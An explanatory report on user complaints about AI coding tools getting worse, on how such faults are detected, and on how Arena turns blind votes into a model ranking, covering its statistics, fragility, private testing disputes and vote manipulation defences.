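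The volume of complaints was a poor guide to when the tool was faulty. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the anger on 14 April, after Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the second, and two days before the third. Some people may have been running an older copy of the software, but complaints can also continue after a fault has gone.

Saved logs are better evidence than memory of whether a model has got worse. LeadDev reports on a user who analysed 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls (individual actions a model takes, such as opening a file). Such records can show that a model's behaviour changed around a particular date. To rule out a change in their own projects as the cause, the user would have to repeat some of the same work.

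### An investigation with no single cause

OpenAI had a less clear-cut case with Codex, its coding tool. Complaints grew around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, although the company saw nothing wrong in its main usage figures. On 31 October, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had investigated and found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

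The team did find several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A fault in how the software chose tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean. The fault affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

People had also changed how they used Codex. More sessions had become long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell each time this happened. Users were also connecting more outside tools, and the team advised them to keep their set-ups simple. A user who did both would get worse results from the same model, even if their standards had not risen.

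Users complained that tasks were taking longer, but the system's response times had improved overall. In a few sessions, however, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer waits, so users in those sessions may have described their experience correctly.

Even a thorough investigation can miss a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes one that first shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Johnzfitch reported it on 8 January 2026 with the cause, a way to reproduce it and performance measurements, and a fix followed the next day. In May 2026 OpenAI acted much faster on complaints about GPT-5.5 in Codex. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that the company acknowledged them on 15 May and announced a day later that it had fixed two faults that could explain them.

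These cases show that real faults can last for weeks while a provider's own tests look normal. We can't use them to estimate how often complainers are right, because companies have more reason to publish an explanation when they find a fault than when they find nothing. Outsiders also can't check whether the faults that companies describe account for all the complaints.

### Testing the same model every day

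Providers' tests can miss faults because they don't match how customers use the product. In spring 2026, many of Anthropic's staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated experiment hid the deletion of reasoning in most of their sessions. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

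Outsiders can run their own tests. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes how an independent group began running Claude Code every day on selected programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro after the September 2025 postmortem. The tracker uses the latest public release, so it measures the product customers get. It can't show by itself whether a drop comes from the model or from the software around it.

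Daily tests need many tasks to detect small faults. Suppose a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the model normally solves half of them. Each day's result is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point drop, the tracker needs about 100 results from before the drop and 100 from after it, which takes two days each. For a three-point drop, it needs about 4,400 from each period, which takes 87 days each. Repeating the same tasks lowers these numbers somewhat, but a tracker of this size would still have had little chance of detecting a three-point drop that lasted four days.

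If the tracker flags every day that differs from the long-run average at the 5% significance level, it will also raise about 18 false alarms a year, half of them for declines. If its tasks run without a break, it would miss any fault that appears only after an hour's pause.

### What a burst of complaints is evidence of

How quickly complaints grow helps to show what is causing them. At the pace that Chen, Zheng and Zhu found, stricter standards add less than one rejection per hundred comparisons in two weeks. Stricter standards can explain why people slowly become less satisfied with a model over a year, but they can hardly explain why complaints multiply within days. A sudden burst is better evidence that something in the product changed, or that the complaints themselves are spreading. People who read that a model has got worse may start to look for mistakes, and they will find some by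 chance even if the model hasn't changed.

Specific symptoms are stronger evidence than a general sense of decline, because users' rising standards could explain a general sense of decline but not a model switching to Korean. Users are less reliable at identifying the cause. Willison (2026) concluded that the Claude Code complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. According to The Decoder, people often mistake a change in tools or infrastructure for a worse model.

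The most useful check requires users to save a set of prompts and the model's answers before anything goes wrong. If the model later seems worse, they can run the same prompts again and compare the old and new answers without knowing which are which. Because the same person judges both sets on the same day, a change in that person's standards affects both equally. If the old answers win clearly, the product has changed. A slight decline can take hundreds of comparisons to detect, but a severe fault will show up in far fewer.

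Running the prompts on a dated version of the model through the API then helps locate the fault. In the spring 2026 case, Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a good result there and a bad one in Claude Code would have suggested that the fault was in Claude Code.

If the old and new answers seem about equally good, the user can rate the old answers again without looking at the earlier ratings. Lower ratings for the same text mean the user has become stricter. If those ratings haven't changed either, harder tasks are the most likely remaining explanation for one person's complaint. For a wave of complaints, a researcher would also have to check whether the same people are complaining. Saved answers to single prompts would not reveal a fault that appears only in long sessions, so the set should include a few complete sessions, including any pauses.

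## How votes become a ranking and how exact the ranking is

Arena ranks 427 models, and nobody has tried them all. In each vote, a person compares two answers to the same prompt, so Arena needs a formula to combine millions of votes from people who asked different questions and saw different models.

### What happens in a battle

Arena calls each blind comparison a battle. A visitor reads two anonymous answers to a prompt and can ask the same two models follow-up questions before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or neither. Once the visitor votes, the site reveals the models' names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), draws new models for the next prompt.

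LMArena told visitors there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure which answer was better, so the count probably leaves out some close contests.

Since March 2026 the site has also turned 10% of ordinary one-model conversations into battles partway through, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena began counting these votes in May and found two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. For each bias, Arena added to its formula a term that estimates the advantage and subtracts it.

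Arena also removes some votes before it calculates the scores, such as those from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It drops the rare battles that paired a model with itself, too. Those battles can't help rank the models, but they could serve as a placebo test of the voters, like the identical potato chips.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model one score. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

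P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

If A leads by 20 points, the exponent is −20 ÷ 400 = −0.05, and 10^−0.05 is 0.891, so A should win 1 ÷ 1.891 = 52.9% of the time. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Arena could add 500 points to every score without changing any prediction, so a score of 1,500 isn't "7% better" than 1,400.

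The software chooses the scores that would make the recorded votes most probable. In the simplest version, this means adjusting the scores until each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Surprising results therefore affect the scores most. If a model's predicted chance of winning a battle is 90%, a win puts it 0.1 wins above its predicted number, while a loss puts it 0.9 below.

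The formula can also compare two models that voters have never judged side by side. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, A should beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

Arena normally counts a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls scores together. It also publishes a version of the leaderboard without ties. In November 2026, that version excluded about a quarter of the votes for the top three models, and the first model led the fourth by 24 points instead of 19. The top models were in the same order on both lists, but a gap of a given size doesn't mean quite the same thing on each.

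The scores measure only how models compare with each other. A voter who rejects both answers can't lower both models' scores, and no score would change if every model improved equally.

### How many votes a gap requires

The formula used to calculate how many comparisons the grant writer should plan also works for Arena. The table shows how many decisive votes (excluding ties) between two models are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between them.

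| Gap in points | Expected wins for the stronger model | Decisive direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% | about 19,400 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 400 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 105 |
| 400 | 90.9% | about 12 |

Arena has far fewer direct votes than this for most close pairs. Its 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, so its 9.2 million votes average about 100 per pair. That is barely enough to detect a 100-point gap from direct votes alone. Many pairs have no votes because Arena retired one model before adding the other.

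The ranking is more exact than these numbers suggest because the formula uses every battle a model has fought, whoever the opponent was. A share of wins based on n votes is uncertain by about 98 ÷ √n percentage points either way. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point is worth about 7 points of score. A model's score is therefore uncertain by roughly

± 680 ÷ √n

This rough calculation gives ±10.4 points for a model with 4,273 votes and ±4.7 for one with 20,779. Arena lists these two models, the leaders in November 2026, with ±10 and ±5.

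Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard, which corresponds to an uncertainty of about ±22 points in its score. Lists for narrower categories can include models with far fewer votes. In December 2025, the top model on one small text list had 179 votes and a score of 1503 ± 47, so its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

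### Confidence intervals and ranks

The range around each score is a 95% confidence interval. If the same kind of voters repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that the model would get from unlimited votes. On a list of 427 models, about 21 intervals would miss it. The intervals account only for random variation in the votes, not for any bias that the voters share.

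Arena used to give models the same rank when the intervals couldn't separate them. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several could share first place. In November 2025 Arena replaced this with a unique rank for each model and a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that the intervals allow. These were the top four a year later:

| Rank | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
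|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The leader's score could be as low as 1516. The intervals of the second and third models both extend above that, so the leader could be third. The fourth model's score could be at most 1513, which is below the lowest plausible scores of the top two, so it can rank no higher than third.

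Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule is cautious. The scores of the first and third models differ by 15 points. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points, so voters probably prefer the first model even though the two intervals overlap slightly. Calculating the uncertainty of the difference is a better way to compare two models than looking for overlap.

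### One model under two names

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study mainly about companies' private testing of model variants, also describes an experiment in which researchers submitted identical copies of one model to Arena under two names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1054. The researchers concluded that the same model could get substantially different scores.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected this because the intervals overlapped. The scores differed by 15 points, but the first was uncertain by 27 points and the second by about 20, so the difference was uncertain by about 34. Two identical models would score at least 15 points apart in nearly four out of ten such tests, so the result is no sign of a fault in Arena's method.

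Both sides are right about different things. LMArena was defending its intervals, and the duplicates' scores were consistent with them. The researchers were describing what happens when people read a score without its interval. On the November 2026 leaderboard, 15 points separated 3rd place from 11th, so a developer whose model happened to get the lower of the two copies' scores could lose eight places and the publicity that comes with a higher rank.

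One pair of duplicates is also a weak test of Arena's confidence intervals. If they were a third too narrow, a difference of 15 points would still be unsurprising. A proper check would compare dozens of duplicate pairs, with thousands of votes each, to see whether the difference falls outside its stated uncertainty for about one pair in twenty.

### Removing two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also be fragile because its order depends on a few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched 57,477 early Chatbot Arena votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader. Testing every combination was impractical, since there are 1.65 billion ways to remove just two votes. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation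 proves that the leader changes, but the search may have missed a smaller set.

Removing two votes was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for programming projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to check the answers, and it predicted that most users would have preferred GPT-4's. Tamara Broderick, who led the research, suggested that the voters ["mis-clicked or weren't paying attention"](S18), though nobody can know.

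The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* also reports Broderick's point that a model whose top rank depends on two or three votes can't be expected to outperform the others consistently.

This result is unsurprising when the lead is tiny. Suppose a model has 2,000 votes and wins about 70% of its battles. Removing two losses in battles it had a 90% predicted chance of winning would raise its score by about 0.7 points. If removing two votes can reverse the order, the gap was probably around a point or less. A model with a one-point lead is expected to beat the other 50.1% of the time, so the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied.

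Losing votes by accident is much less likely to change the leader than deliberately removing the most damaging ones. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes (about 575) at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 out of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97. They also found that under the older system of shared ranks, which takes the intervals into account, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place.

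The result was very different for MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with votes from experts, mostly graduate students. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions explain the difference. Both may have helped, but MT-Bench had only six models, so a near-tie at the top was less likely.

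The percentages also exaggerate the contrast. The two votes removed from Chatbot Arena were 0.003% of its total and the 92 removed from MT-Bench were 2.7%, but Chatbot Arena's votes were spread over 64 models. Its average model had about 1,800 votes, compared with about 1,100 on MT-Bench, and every vote that Huang and colleagues removed involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

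Another of their tests separates the effect of the leader's margin from the effect of the judges' quality. They deleted every battle involving the second-placed model, which left the leader with a weaker rival. Changing the leader then took 38 votes instead of two. When they deleted the models from second to fifth place, it took 63. The voters and prompts came from the same crowd, so the wider margin explains most of the increase.

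Basketball rankings are similarly sensitive, even though game scores don't depend on anyone's opinion. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed which team ranked first. Careless voters can add noise to a ranking, but when the top contenders are close, removing a few results can change their order even if every result is correct.

### Changing votes and the whole order

Two models can swap places at the top with little change to the rest of the list. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the leader in the same Chatbot Arena data by removing five votes, reversing the outcomes of three, or adding nine. Huang and colleagues had changed it by removing only two, so these numbers are upper limits on the smallest number of changes needed.

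The researchers then measured how many changes it took to lift a model so far above its neighbour that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Across seven datasets, this took on average about 13 times as many changes as reversing their order. Around 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, removing two votes reversed the order of two neighbours, but separating their confidence intervals took 19.

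To measure the effect on the whole list, they used Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every possible pair:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs that changed order)

A τ of 1 means that the order is unchanged. Reversing the 30 most damaging votes lowered τ to about 0.985, which means that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Removing 30 votes gave a τ of about 0.994, or about six pairs, and changing 30 votes at random had almost no effect. Someone using the list to tell strong models from weak ones would hardly notice these changes.

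Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model and all its battles, which made up about 6% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank and one moved by ten places. Some of this movement comes from having fewer votes, but it also shows that a model's rank depends partly on which opponents Arena keeps available for battles.

### One score for each model

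If the Bradley–Terry formula described voters perfectly, the choice of opponents would affect only how exact a score is. The formula assumes that one number per model is enough to predict how any model will do against any other. It is closely related to psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available.

The economist Gérard Debreu described a case in which this fails. Suppose someone chooses between two recordings of the same piece of music. Because the recordings are so alike, a small advantage, such as clearer sound, can settle the choice nearly every time. Against a completely different piece, that advantage hardly matters, because the choice depends on taste. The better recording therefore beats the other one more often than you would expect from their results against other music.

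Language models have many near-twins, such as two dated versions of the same model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether Arena's voters treat them like Debreu's recordings. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they sorted the pairs by how closely the models were related. They then multiplied the gap between two scores by a number k that could differ for each kind of pair:

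log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models. A higher value means that voters prefer the stronger model more often than the scores imply.

| Relationship | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

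Results against other models implied that the large version of Meta's Llama 3 would win 60.3% of its direct contests with the small version, a gap of about 73 points. It actually won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, a gap of about 105 points.

Voters also declared ties more often between versions of one model (44% of battles) than between unrelated models (35%). When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half a win, as Arena does, the three values of k fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The error in the odds is therefore smaller on Arena's usual scale than the table suggests.

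A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave values in the same direction (1.24, 1.15 and 1.17). Together they differed significantly from 1, but each was uncertain. When the researchers applied a correction from the older votes to the newer ones, the improvement in the predicted odds was too small to confirm. The effect is well supported for the early data, but its present size is less clear.

Arena's votes can't test the full axiom, because a battle never has a third option. Bakshi and colleagues therefore asked four language models to choose among two or three answers. When the third answer came from a near-copy of A, it took votes mostly from A, as Debreu's example predicts. The odds of an outsider beating A were about 10% higher than when the third answer was unrelated. The effect was much weaker, and not statistically clear, when they compared choices on the same prompt. Part of the effect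 may arise because related models do well and badly on the same prompts.

On held-out votes, the ordinary scores made the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. This hardly matters for most readers. If the scores give one version a 55% chance against another, even a correction factor (k) of 1.37 raises it only to 57%. The correction barely changed the order of the leaderboard, moving the average model by 2.2 points and none by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

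The error matters more to a company deciding whether its new version beats the old one, and votes comparing each version with other models can't remove it. In a simulation, the win rate predicted from such indirect votes stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, no matter how many there were. About 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 points, and more direct votes would improve the estimate further.

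The same study suggests that the intervals are slightly too narrow. The variance in results between pairs of models was 1.71 times what the formula predicts from chance alone in the older data, and 1.13 times in the newer data. Intervals that ignore this extra variation would need to be about 30% wider for the older votes and 6% wider for the newer ones.

### Large gaps, small gaps and first place

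Despite all these problems, a gap of 100 points is reliable evidence of what Arena's voters prefer. It is many times larger than the usual uncertainty, and neither a handful of mistaken votes nor a correction for related models could reverse it. But such gaps are rare among the models people are likely to choose between. In November 2026, more than 120 models were within 100 points of the leader. Even with a 100-point gap, voters are expected to prefer the lower-rated model's answer about a third of the time.

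A gap of 20 points is usually real if both models have at least 10,000 votes, because the uncertainty in the difference is then about 10 points. With 1,000 votes each, the uncertainty is about 30 points, and the order could easily be wrong. But even with a real gap of 20 points, the stronger model wins only 53 times in 100, so users may reasonably choose between the two by price or by a trial on their own tasks.

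A difference of a few points is no basis for choosing one model over another. Only 26 points separated 10th place from 50th, so a small change in score could move a model many places. If a company reports that its model rose from 30th to 20th, the model may have gained about six points.

Which model is in first place is less certain than how far the leader is ahead of a typical model, because the leader has the highest of many uncertain scores. Suppose ten models are equally good and each score is uncertain by 6 points. On average, the highest score will be nearly 5 points too high and about 9 points above the lowest. More votes reduce this error, but new models start with few votes, and one can take the lead before its score has settled.

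On 22 November 2026 Arena had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place, 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google. By the formula, Carbon would win 51 of 100 votes against Argon. With intervals like those in the table of the top four, the lead is uncertain by about 11 points, so the votes don't establish which model people prefer. They do support the claim that both are among the few models Arena's voters like best.

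## Who is tested, who votes and who gains

Arena's confidence intervals don't account for how a developer chose the model it entered, which people came to vote, or who stood to gain from the result. Collecting more votes in the same way corrects few of the resulting errors.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared in April 2025, is the most detailed criticism of Arena on these points. It combines records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of its researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and competes with the firms they criticise. Others come from universities such as Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The paper discloses the Cohere connection and explains that the study grew out of the company's experience of submitting models. LMArena disputed several of the charges and accepted others.

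### Testing many versions in private

A developer that tests an unreleased model under a codename receives its score privately. The researchers collected battles between January and March 2025 and attributed 27 such models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Arena's leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. The startup Reka had one private model, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are approximate because the researchers relied on the models' responses about their own origin.

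The researchers called this an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The early policy from LMSYS (2024) partly supports this claim. It describes anonymous tests, private results and the developer's right to withdraw a model, but it doesn't mention that a developer may test several versions at once. LMArena promised to make this explicit.

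LMArena also said that any developer could test as many versions as its system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But according to the researchers, Cohere learned of the practice only in November 2024, when it asked why one of its models appeared in so few battles. The two sides still disagree about whether smaller developers had the same opportunity in practice.

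### What the best of 27 gains

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions that voters like equally well and releases the one with the highest score. The scores will differ by chance, and the highest will be, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The average gap is 0.56 standard errors for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

A standard error is about half the "±" figure on the leaderboard. With 3,000 votes for each version, it is roughly 6 points, so the best of 27 versions will look about 13 points too good. With 1,000 votes each, the best will look about 22 points too good. For 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, the same calculation gives 14 points, close to LMArena's estimate of about 11.

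This error fades if new votes keep arriving after the choice, because they don't share the luck of the old ones:

remaining error = original error × old votes ÷ all votes

LMArena is right that the error shrinks with new votes, from 13 points to about 2 after 17,000, but it is largest when a model is new and its rank gets the most publicity. At the time, if LMArena had tested a model privately before release, it published the score once the model had 2,000 votes, including those from the private test.

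*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from simulations, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from twenty requires only 27.

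However, voters do like some versions of a model more than others, and this raises the top score more than luck does. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will score about 42 points above the average version. Only about 4 of those points are luck, and the other 38 are a real difference that will remain however many people vote.

LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version Arena's voters like best may not be the best one for accountants or programmers. A company that chooses a version by testing candidates on customers' work will probably gain less on Arena, even if its model is more useful.

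The researchers also tried this on Arena itself. They entered two versions of a Cohere model, each slightly ahead on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point difference is uncertain by about 35 points, so it is barely large enough to rule out chance. If the difference is real, picking the better version gains 19 points on average over picking one at random.

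In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that LMArena's first replies didn't address the unpublished scores. He asked for a footnote on any top-ranked model stating how many versions its developer tested and how the others scored. Readers could then judge whether the developer had made a generally popular model or picked one lucky or specially adapted version.

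### The Llama 4 Maverick case

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model ranked second on Arena. The ranked model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked around 32nd.

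The experimental version placed second because voters preferred its answers. The mistake was to treat its rank as evidence about a different model with almost the same name. More votes would have measured the experimental version more precisely but given the public no more information about the model they could use. The case also suggests that a developer can raise a model's rank substantially by adapting it to voters' preferences, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

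Arena now lets developers publish a score before a model's release only if they confirm in writing that the version tested is identical to the one they will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

### Who receives the data

The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, whereas Reka's highest share was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

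LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models because it excluded open-weight models such as Llama. LMArena's own figure was 40.9%. The current version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 38.6% for open-weight and fully open-source models combined. The two sides now nearly agree on the numbers but still disagree about whether the distribution is fair.

Extra battles make a model's score more precise but don't raise it on average. Their main benefit to a developer is the prompts. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, while one whose model runs on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so practicing on past prompts can help a model in later battles.

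To find out how useful Arena data is, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with different shares of that data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

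| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but a less convincing reason to expect no gain, because ArenaHard ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters do. The exam result is also limited evidence that the improvement was narrow, because a multiple-choice exam wouldn't detect clearer explanations or better writing.

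In October 2026, Arena reported training image models on 5 million of its votes, combined with scores on written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. Training on Arena's votes can therefore help a model win votes on Arena, at least for images. The written criteria may account for part of the gain, and the same approach may work less well for text.

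### Models that stop appearing

Arena has to retire old models to make room for new ones. The researchers found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They called the unlisted removals "silent" and argued that these hurt open models most. The difference in removal rates is modest, at 80% for proprietary models, 88% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open-source ones.

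A retired model's score is based on prompts from before its retirement. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that was unusually good at Russian but retired early would have missed most of the battles in which that skill would have helped it.

The researchers simulated the problem with four invented models and two kinds of task. When they withdrew one model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks was changing, the final ranking changed. But they had given the models extreme strengths and weaknesses, with one beating another 90% of the time on one task and only 20% on the other. The simulation shows that removing models can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorts Arena's. The risk is greatest when someone compares a current model with one that was retired years ago, since current models get much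 the same prompts.

### Who comes to vote

Anyone can vote on Arena, and according to its FAQ the voters include enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. But they choose to take part, so they may not resemble AI users in general. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes them as leaning towards software developers. It cites a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

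An unrepresentative crowd can put the wrong model first for everyone else. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and other people prefer it 45% of the time. If 60% of voters are programmers, A wins

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 54%

If only 20% of users are programmers, A would win 48% of the time among all users, but a million more votes from the same crowd would still give 54%.

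In November 2025 Arena added eight rankings for occupational fields, including law and medicine, and one for the 5.5% of prompts that it classed as expert-level. A lawyer can now look at the legal ranking instead of the overall one. But Arena sorts these votes by the prompt, not by the voter's profession, so the person judging a legal answer may not be a lawyer.

The crowd's prompts can also change when Arena changes its rules. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary conversations, in which prompts are longer and harder and more often involve coding. Models that are good at coding may gain from this without having improved.

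### Careless and hostile votes

Some visitors probably click without reading. If 10% of votes are random, a model that careful voters would choose 64% of the time wins

0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 62.6%

so a lead of 100 points shrinks to about 90. Random votes pull the scores together and add noise, but they don't favour any particular model. With enough votes, the order would still come out right.

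Careless votes can move models several places in the rankings. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced 10% of about 55,000 early Arena votes with random ones and followed three models. One rose five places, another fell five and the third stayed where it was. Noise would produce movement in both directions. Nobody has measured how many of Arena's voters are careless.

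Hostile votes are a form of shared bias. Suppose a model would normally win half its battles. If 10% of the votes in those battles always go to it, it wins 55%, which raises its score by about 35 points. When Zhao and colleagues gave each of their three models a 10% share of such votes, all three rose by at least four places. More honest votes help only if the number of hostile votes doesn't grow too.

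Arena can't just discard the votes of people who disagree with the majority, because careful judges disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but their agreement was only slightly above chance, and on some measures below it. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since honest voters tend to agree more about models than about single answers. They also suggest asking voters to explain their choices.

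A voter who wants to help a particular model has to know which answer it wrote. Arena hides the names, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that the answers can often reveal the model. The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with it on defences, including bot detection, limits on how fast one user can vote, checks for malicious users, CAPTCHAs and logins. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is reassuring about crude attacks, but the votes in a careful attack might look like those of an ordinary fan.

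Imperfect blinding matters even when nobody cheats, because someone who recognises the style of a model they use every day may vote partly on its reputation. Filters for bots and abnormal voters won't catch this, but Arena could check for it as the grant writer did, by asking some visitors to guess the models' names before revealing them.

### What Arena changed

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, later versions of the policy and the site's changelog record several changes since the dispute.

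| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The policy states that developers may test several versions before release |
| June 2025 | Arena starts a public list of retired models |
| July 2025 | Stronger filters remove votes on heavily repeated prompts (about 10% of votes) and on attempts to reveal a model's identity (under 4%) |
| September 2025 | A new filter removes votes from people with abnormal voting patterns |
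| September 2025 | Models tested before release carry a "preliminary" label until they have enough new votes |
| By April 2026 | Developers who publish a score early must confirm that the tested and released models are identical |

The "preliminary" label is a warning about the luck in a score that a developer selected, but it doesn't include the number of versions the developer tried. The policy also doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

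Arena did not adopt the two changes that *The Leaderboard Illusion* treated as most urgent, which were to publish the score of every version a developer tests and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Developers can still test as many versions as Arena has room for, withdraw any of them and keep the scores private. New votes will correct for luck in the published score, but outsiders still can't tell how much of a model's lead comes from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters.

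### Arena's customers

In 2024 Arena relied entirely on donated money, cloud computing and model access, which LMSYS said came with no strings attached. Arena now sells evaluations, and its customers include developers whose models it ranks. In a podcast, TechCrunch (2026) asked the founders how they could build a neutral benchmark when the companies they rank are also their backers. Arena presents itself as the neutral third party that AI needs, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on its latest funding.

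A conflict of interest could affect Arena's rankings without anyone altering a score. Arena decides how many private versions it has room for, how often each model appears, when a model retires and which votes to filter out. These are all judgment calls, and a company may lean towards the choice that suits its customers without noticing. Capping private tests, for instance, would take away something that large developers evidently value. But developers cite Arena's rankings because the public trusts them, so Arena would lose a great deal if people caught it favouring a customer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* accuses Arena of favouring large companies, but not of selling ranks.

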